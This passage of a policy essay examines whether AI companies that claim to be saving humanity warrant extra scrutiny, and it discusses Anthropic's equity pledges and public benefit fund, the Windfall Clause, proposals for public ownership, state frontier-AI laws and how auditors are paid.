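A company can easily publish a mission statement, hire more safety staff or call for a pause that depends on everyone else. Refusing a customer's terms is much harder to fake when it puts large sums at risk and a rival accepts those terms, so the Pentagon dispute is better evidence of Anthropic's motives than the company's six-week training delay. Criticism from evaluators who have seen a company's private records is also hard to fake, as long as the company can't choose what they publish. Lawsuits can provide similar evidence. Musk lost his case, but it brought out documents about Altman's investments that OpenAI did not want to publicize.

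Some of the most useful evidence is still missing. No frontier company publishes a list of every time its safety staff asked for a delay, with the reason and the company's decision. Such a list would show how often the company refused to delay as well as how often it agreed. If the details were too sensitive, companies could let evaluators publish a summary. They could also report what share of their computing power goes to safety, using a definition that an outsider has checked.

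The largest gap in the evidence concerns how much AI companies speed each other up. OpenAI and Anthropic keep internal plans that should show when they expected to train and release each model. If evaluators could compare the plans from before and after a rival's launch, they might learn how often one company's success made another hurry. Anthropic's defenders and critics disagree about whether it has made other developers more careful or only faster, and without these records both sides have to rely on the recollections of people who worked there.

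## Whether a claim to be saving humanity calls for closer scrutiny

Outsiders can't see the plans that would show whether Anthropic and OpenAI make the race safer, so the public has to take a good deal on trust. Some critics think that a company with such a grand purpose deserves less trust than an ordinary one. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. When humanity's survival is at stake, almost any cost looks small, so people who believe they are saving humanity can excuse almost anything.
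2. Nobody can easily prove them wrong.
3. They judge for themselves whether the claim is true, and they grow rich if they decide that it is.
4. They take decisions for billions of people who never authorised them.
5. So outsiders should examine a company that profits under such a claim more closely than they examine other companies.

### Enormous stakes as an excuse

Suppose Alder, the imagined developer that lied to a regulator, calculates that its lie cuts the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that saves 80,000 lives on average, so the lie would look worthwhile even if it led to 1,000 deaths. Counting future generations makes the number far larger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives, assuming that the Earth could support 10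 million billion more people before it became uninhabitable. Peter Singer, who takes the risk of extinction seriously, warned in 2021 that this way of thinking can make every other problem seem almost insignificant and justify almost any means.

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, took such reasoning unusually far. He said he was making money to give it away, partly to prevent catastrophes. His businesses also invested about $500 million in Anthropic. In 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it, and Bankman-Fried was willing to take it repeatedly. Each round raises the expected value by 2%, but after ten rounds the chance that anything is left is about 0.1%. In 2023 a jury convicted him of defrauding his customers. Nobody can show that his philosophy caused the fraud,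 and many people steal without holding such a philosophy.

Some critics dispute the size of the stakes. David Thorstad pointed out in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that preventing a catastrophe now is worth less if another is likely later. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity would survive four more centuries on average. Halving the risk in this century alone would add half a century to that average, and it would add the same amount if the risk were only 1% per century. The benefit becomes astronomical only if humanity will be much safer after some dangerous period, which is roughly what AI companies believe about the arrival of powerful AI. Even without counting future generations, the lives of the eight billion people alive today are enough to make Alder's lie seem minor by comparison.

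A better objection is that high stakes magnify a company's mistakes as much as its successes. If the lie has a 51% chance of lowering the risk of human extinction by 0.001 percentage points and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount, it saves 1,600 lives on average, but with the percentages reversed it causes 1,600 deaths. No company can predict a lie's effect on that risk well enough to tell 51% from 49%. So people who take the stakes seriously have more reason to want somebody else to check their judgement.

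Reasoning that it is protecting humanity can lead a company to excuse too much, but that danger doesn't show that any company has done so. In February 2026, Anthropic could have told itself that keeping the Pentagon's favour would help it protect humanity, but it refused the Pentagon's terms.

### A claim that is hard to refute

Whatever happens, a safety company can say that things would have been worse without it. But the critics' claim that Anthropic has made a catastrophe more likely is just as hard to refute, so this problem weakens their case as much as that of the company's defenders.

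Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic's governance arrangements leave it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society, which gives it an advantage over its critics. Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, complains that its disclosures about public benefit describe effort rather than results. Anthropic could reduce the problem by publishing predictions with dates, such as how many serious security failures it expects next year or which rivals will adopt a new safeguard, and letting someone else score them. Repeated bad predictions would be hard to explain away, though a few good ones wouldn't prove that the company makes humanity safer.

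### Judging one's own case for money

Experiments on bargaining show that having a stake in an outcome can quickly affect people's judgement. Linda Babcock and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of students the papers from a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, in which the injured man wanted $100,000. One student played the injured man and the other the driver. Each privately guessed what a judge had awarded, and was paid a bonus for a close guess. When students knew their roles before reading, those playing the injured man guessed nearly $19,000 more on average than those playing the driver. When they learned their roles only after reading, the gap was about $7,000. The students' roles therefore biased their guesses mostly by affecting how they read the evidence, despite the bonus for accuracy.

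Larger interests have similar effects outside the laboratory. In a 2017 review, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies of drugs and medical devices reached favourable conclusions about a third more often when the manufacturer had sponsored them. Most of the researchers were presumably honest. Companies may also choose to fund studies they expect to go well, so bias explains only part of the gap.

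Admitting a conflict of interest may not help much. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars up close. Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the estimate was too high suggested about $20. When these advisers had to disclose how they were paid, they suggested about $24, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised discounted the advice too little.

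This is the critics' strongest evidence. Anthropic's staff judge how dangerous their own models are, and a frightening answer could cost each co-founder more than most governments spend on AI safety in a year. The staff also have good reasons to be accurate, as the students did.

### Authority that nobody granted

John Locke held that governments get their authority from the consent of the governed. By that standard no AI company has authority, since nobody asked the people of Bangladesh or Peru whether they would accept a 10% chance of extinction. But no government has everyone's consent either, and requiring it for new technologies would let any one person block vaccines or the printing press. Holding AI back also affects people who never agreed to it, such as patients who would have lived if a cure had come sooner.

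Joseph Raz proposed a different test in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Roughly, an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by relying on their own judgement. A company that understood AI better than anyone else might meet this test on technical questions, such as how to test a model for hidden abilities. But how much danger to accept in return for faster cures isn't a technical question, and engineers have no special knowledge of what other people would choose.

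Philip Pettit, the philosopher of the voting puzzle, argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree if someone can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person is kind and never does. A slave with a gentle master, for example, is still unfree. On this view, a developer that can decide alone whether to endanger everyone has too much power, even if it has good intentions and decides well.

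Elected governments are a rough substitute for consent. A developer that obeys laws made for frontier AI has more authority to go ahead than one working where there are none, though foreigners still have no vote. The objection about consent therefore holds up, but it applies equally to Google, Meta and xAI, which impose the same sort of risk whatever they say about it.

### Four replies from defenders

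Amodei's shares don't make his reasons for building frontier models any worse. But much of what a company tells the public is testimony rather than argument. Anyone can check the reasoning in an essay, whereas hardly anyone outside a company can check its statement that an unreleased model passed a test. Listeners have to rely on the speaker, so it matters whether the speaker stands to gain. For the same reason, courts let lawyers ask witnesses who is paying them.

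Defenders also say that the danger comes from the product. A company's silence about extinction doesn't make its model safer, and inspectors who focused on the companies with the grandest missions might neglect xAI, which got a failing grade from the Future of Life Institute. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, go further and blame the whole economy. They argue that competition, profit and speed push AI development away from safety, and that developing general AI in an economy devoted to endless growth would train it to pursue growth too. The last claim doesn't follow, because a company can sell a model for profit without giving the model that goal, but they are right that these pressures affect every developer.

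This reply defeats the idea of testing Anthropic's models more strictly than xAI's, but it doesn't show that the claim to be saving humanity should go unchecked. In 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration told General Mills that it was marketing Cheerios as a drug, because the boxes said the cereal would lower cholesterol by 4% in six weeks. The cereal was no more dangerous than before, but people had a new reason to rely on it. A company's claim to be protecting humanity also gives people a reason to rely on it, and helps it attract staff and money.

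The third reply is that companies punished for admitting risks will learn to keep quiet. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic already warns investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Suppose a regulator inspected only developers that called their own products dangerous, and each inspection delayed a launch by a month. Every developer could avoid the delay by saying nothing, and the public would lose both the inspections and the warnings. So the duty to accept inspection should depend on what a company builds. Critics can still treat the warning "this could kill everyone" differently from the request "so we should be the ones to build it".

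Making a profit isn't wrong in itself. Drug companies make money by saving lives, and regulators still require them to run trials, which isn't an accusation of greed. A charity's directors can also be biased, since they may want influence or admiration, but the temptation grows with the amount of money at stake.

These replies weaken the critics' argument but do not refute it. Biased judgement and lack of consent are good reasons for outsiders to examine every frontier developer. The other two complaints, that the stakes are enormous and the claim is hard to refute, apply mainly to companies with missions like Anthropic's and OpenAI's. They justify extra checks on anything these companies ask for by citing their missions, such as looser rules, relief from liability or trust in a safety report that nobody else can verify.

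### What Anthropic's founders and staff have pledged

If the founders gave their wealth away, the complaint about growing rich would lose some of its force. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, sets out the terms of Anthropic's main commitments:

| Commitment | Approximate size | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Seven founders' pledge of 80% of their equity | $112 billion at the offer price | Not legally binding, and revocable |
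| Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million shares, worth $74 billion on 23 November | Anthropic has transferred the shares but owns the fund |
| Additions to the fund | 2% of the company for each 50% rise in value | At the board's discretion |
| Employees' pledged shares and the company's match | $23 billion and $53 billion at $95 a share | Anthropic matches pledges three for one or one for one |

The founders' pledge is the largest and the weakest. The S-1 calls it one of several "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided when they will give, how much each year or to whom. They also can't sell most of their shares yet, because their lock-up lasts up to a year. If they keep their word, they will still have about $28 billion between them, or $4 billion each. A 10% fall in the share price would then cost each founder $400 million instead of $2 billion, so the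 temptation would be smaller but not negligible.

The fund is a firmer commitment because the shares have already been transferred. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the fund could make large donations to charities or pay money directly to particular groups, perhaps workers harmed by AI's effect on jobs. Anthropic promises not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. It chose a wholly owned company over a charity for flexibility, but that legal form doesn't itself lock the money into public purposes or require yearly payments, as the law generally does for a private foundation. Anthropic says it will publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months, and the rules it chooses will matter more than the fund's size.

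The arrangement also gives the public a bigger stake when Anthropic grows. According to Canelakes, the first addition would become possible at about $124.50 a share. The price on 4 December was about $4 lower. Like OpenAI's charity, the fund benefits from a higher share price, which could make the people who run the fund less willing to support an expensive delay.

Slashdot's *Anthropic Announces 'Public Benefit Fund', Committing 5% of Its Shares* (2026) quotes a Reuters estimate that the fund, the founders' pledge and the employee programme together dedicate roughly 20% of the company's shares to public purposes. Few large companies have ever promised so much. The page also quotes Lise Buyer, who advises companies on share offerings and called the timing of the fund's announcement mandatory for the offering and "beneficial from an image perspective". Musk, who competes with Anthropic, said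 it should give the shares directly to the public. That would be a real difference, because a founder who gives away $16 billion still decides which diseases or causes get it. Giving therefore reduces the founders' wealth much more than their influence.

### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed a binding version of such a pledge. A company would sign a contract, long before it had any prospect of enormous profits, to donate part of them if they ever came. The amount would depend on the company's profit as a share of everything the world produces in a year:

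| Profit as a share of world output | Share of profit in this band to donate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% on the next $2.41 trillion ($24 billion), and 20% on the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488 billion, a little under a tenth of its profit.

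The proposal is affordable because companies sign early. A company in 2019 with a 1% chance of ever earning that much would have faced an expected cost of about $650 million at 2010 prices, discounted for the long wait. That is only about 60% more than the largest corporate donor in the United States gave in 2015. O'Keefe and colleagues think signing early also makes the clause legal for an ordinary corporation, because courts judge a decision by what directors could expect when they made it. They compare the clause with the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which looked modest then but later brought him more than $5 billion.

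One objection is that governments should tax the money instead. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes might be better, but a clause needs only a company's agreement, and it could send money to people abroad, whom national taxes rarely help. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes the clause as a middle way, since taxes might not be enough if a few laboratories made monopoly profits. The other objection is that companies would avoid paying, either through clever accounting or by refusing outright. The proposal's defenders admit that good drafting can solve only part of this problem.

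OpenAI's record makes that second objection look serious. Its profit caps worked on a similar principle, since investors accepted them in 2019, when enormous profits seemed remote. OpenAI removed them in 2025, when such profits had become easier to imagine. A windfall clause would need a beneficiary outside the company with the right to sue, and preferably no incentive to settle cheaply. It would also have no effect for years, because a company would owe nothing until it earned more than about $100 billion a year, or 0.1% of world output, and Anthropic made an operating loss in its latest quarter.

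### Public ownership

Several American politicians would rather have the public own part of the companies. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, proposes a one-time 50% tax on the largest developers, paid in stock. A government fund would hold the shares, and the government would get as many board seats as the other owners. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his Senate office, adds that an independent commission would vote the shares and block decisions that hurt the public.

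The bill covers AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales and would pay dividends to taxpayers. It is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's non-partisan advisory body, warned that companies or stockholders could challenge the forced transfer as unconstitutional (IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026)).

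Smaller public stakes in AI companies have attracted wider support. President Trump said that making the public partners in AI companies "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5% stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). Wilkins and Tucker (2026, *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*) defend public stakes in major companies and argue that critics overlook the civic benefits.

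Of all these ideas, only the Sanders bill clearly addresses consent as well as money, because it gives elected officials a say in what developers do. It would also improve the owners' incentives. The imagined model earned $10 billion, gave customers $20 billion of extra value and caused $100 billion of expected harm. A government with half the shares would get $5 billion of the profit. If a quarter of the customers' benefit and a quarter of the harm fell on Americans, the country would gain $10 billion in profit and customer benefit but lose $25 billion from the harm. A government that counted all of this would refuse to release the model, whereas an ordinary owner would release it.

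Politicians may not weigh all the effects of a safety rule. Half of Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion in early December, so a rule that took 10% off the share price would cost the public fund $110 billion, and voters would notice smaller dividends sooner than a slightly smaller risk of disaster. The government would then have a financial interest in its own safety decisions, as the companies do now. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the bill would give the government major control over the companies and an incentive never to let them fail. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may want the government as an owner partly for insurance against regulation. A 5% stake without votes seems the worst of these options for safety, since it would give the government a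 reason to protect the share price but no power over the models.

### A risk statement for the public

A company can share its profits without disclosing how dangerous its models are. Chakravorti would have Anthropic publish a "Public Risk Statement" beside its prospectus, describing the harm to people who never bought its shares. He and Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks, many of which have already caused harm. For example, a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged a person in the Netherlands, and a Polish doctor's skills declined because the doctor relied too much on an algorithm. He found that the prospectus mentions such overreliance once and never mentions the loss of skills. Anthropic would have to say in the statement who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

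Many entries in a general register have nothing to do with Anthropic, and a company can reasonably limit its answers to its own products. Still, the idea fills a gap in Delaware law, which lets a public benefit corporation assess itself in a statement it must send only to stockholders. The new statement would need some legal force. Investors can sue over a false prospectus, and without a similar penalty a public statement could easily become marketing.

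### What the law already requires

State laws provide some of this scrutiny. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later, according to a November 2026 article in The Paypers, a trade publication. Illinois also has a law, SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described in July. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to deadlines under it.

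| | Main duties | Outside auditors |
|---|---|---|
| California | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Not required |
| New York, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Similar to California and New York | Every year, from 2028 |
| White House accord | Form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026 | Companies hire their own by the same date |

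The state laws apply to large frontier developers whatever their missions, so they don't punish a company for admitting risks. California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a safety report carries some of the legal force of a prospectus. The penalties are small, though. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is about what Anthropic earned in revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter.

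California requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, so the developer's obligations depend heavily on what it includes. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* explains that the company keeps its compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary and may go further than the law. This is a sensible way to experiment with stricter rules, but it also means that a promise in the voluntary policy doesn't become enforceable under SB 53 merely because Anthropic made it.

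### Who pays the auditor

An audit's reliability depends on the auditor's incentives. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and a factory that disliked an honest report could hire someone else the next year. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) compared the auditors' reports with independent measurements and found that auditors often recorded illegal emissions as just within the limit.

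The researchers then changed the rules for a random half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit. The factories in this group also cut their pollution.

The White House accord resembles the old system in Gujarat, because each company chooses and hires its own auditor. That is better than no audit, particularly if the minimum standards for internal controls due in January 2027 are strict. Illinois could improve on the accord by assigning auditors to companies and paying them from a common fund before its first audits in 2028. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would have raised $17 million from Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. Finding auditors would be harder than funding them, because many of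 the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies or own their shares.
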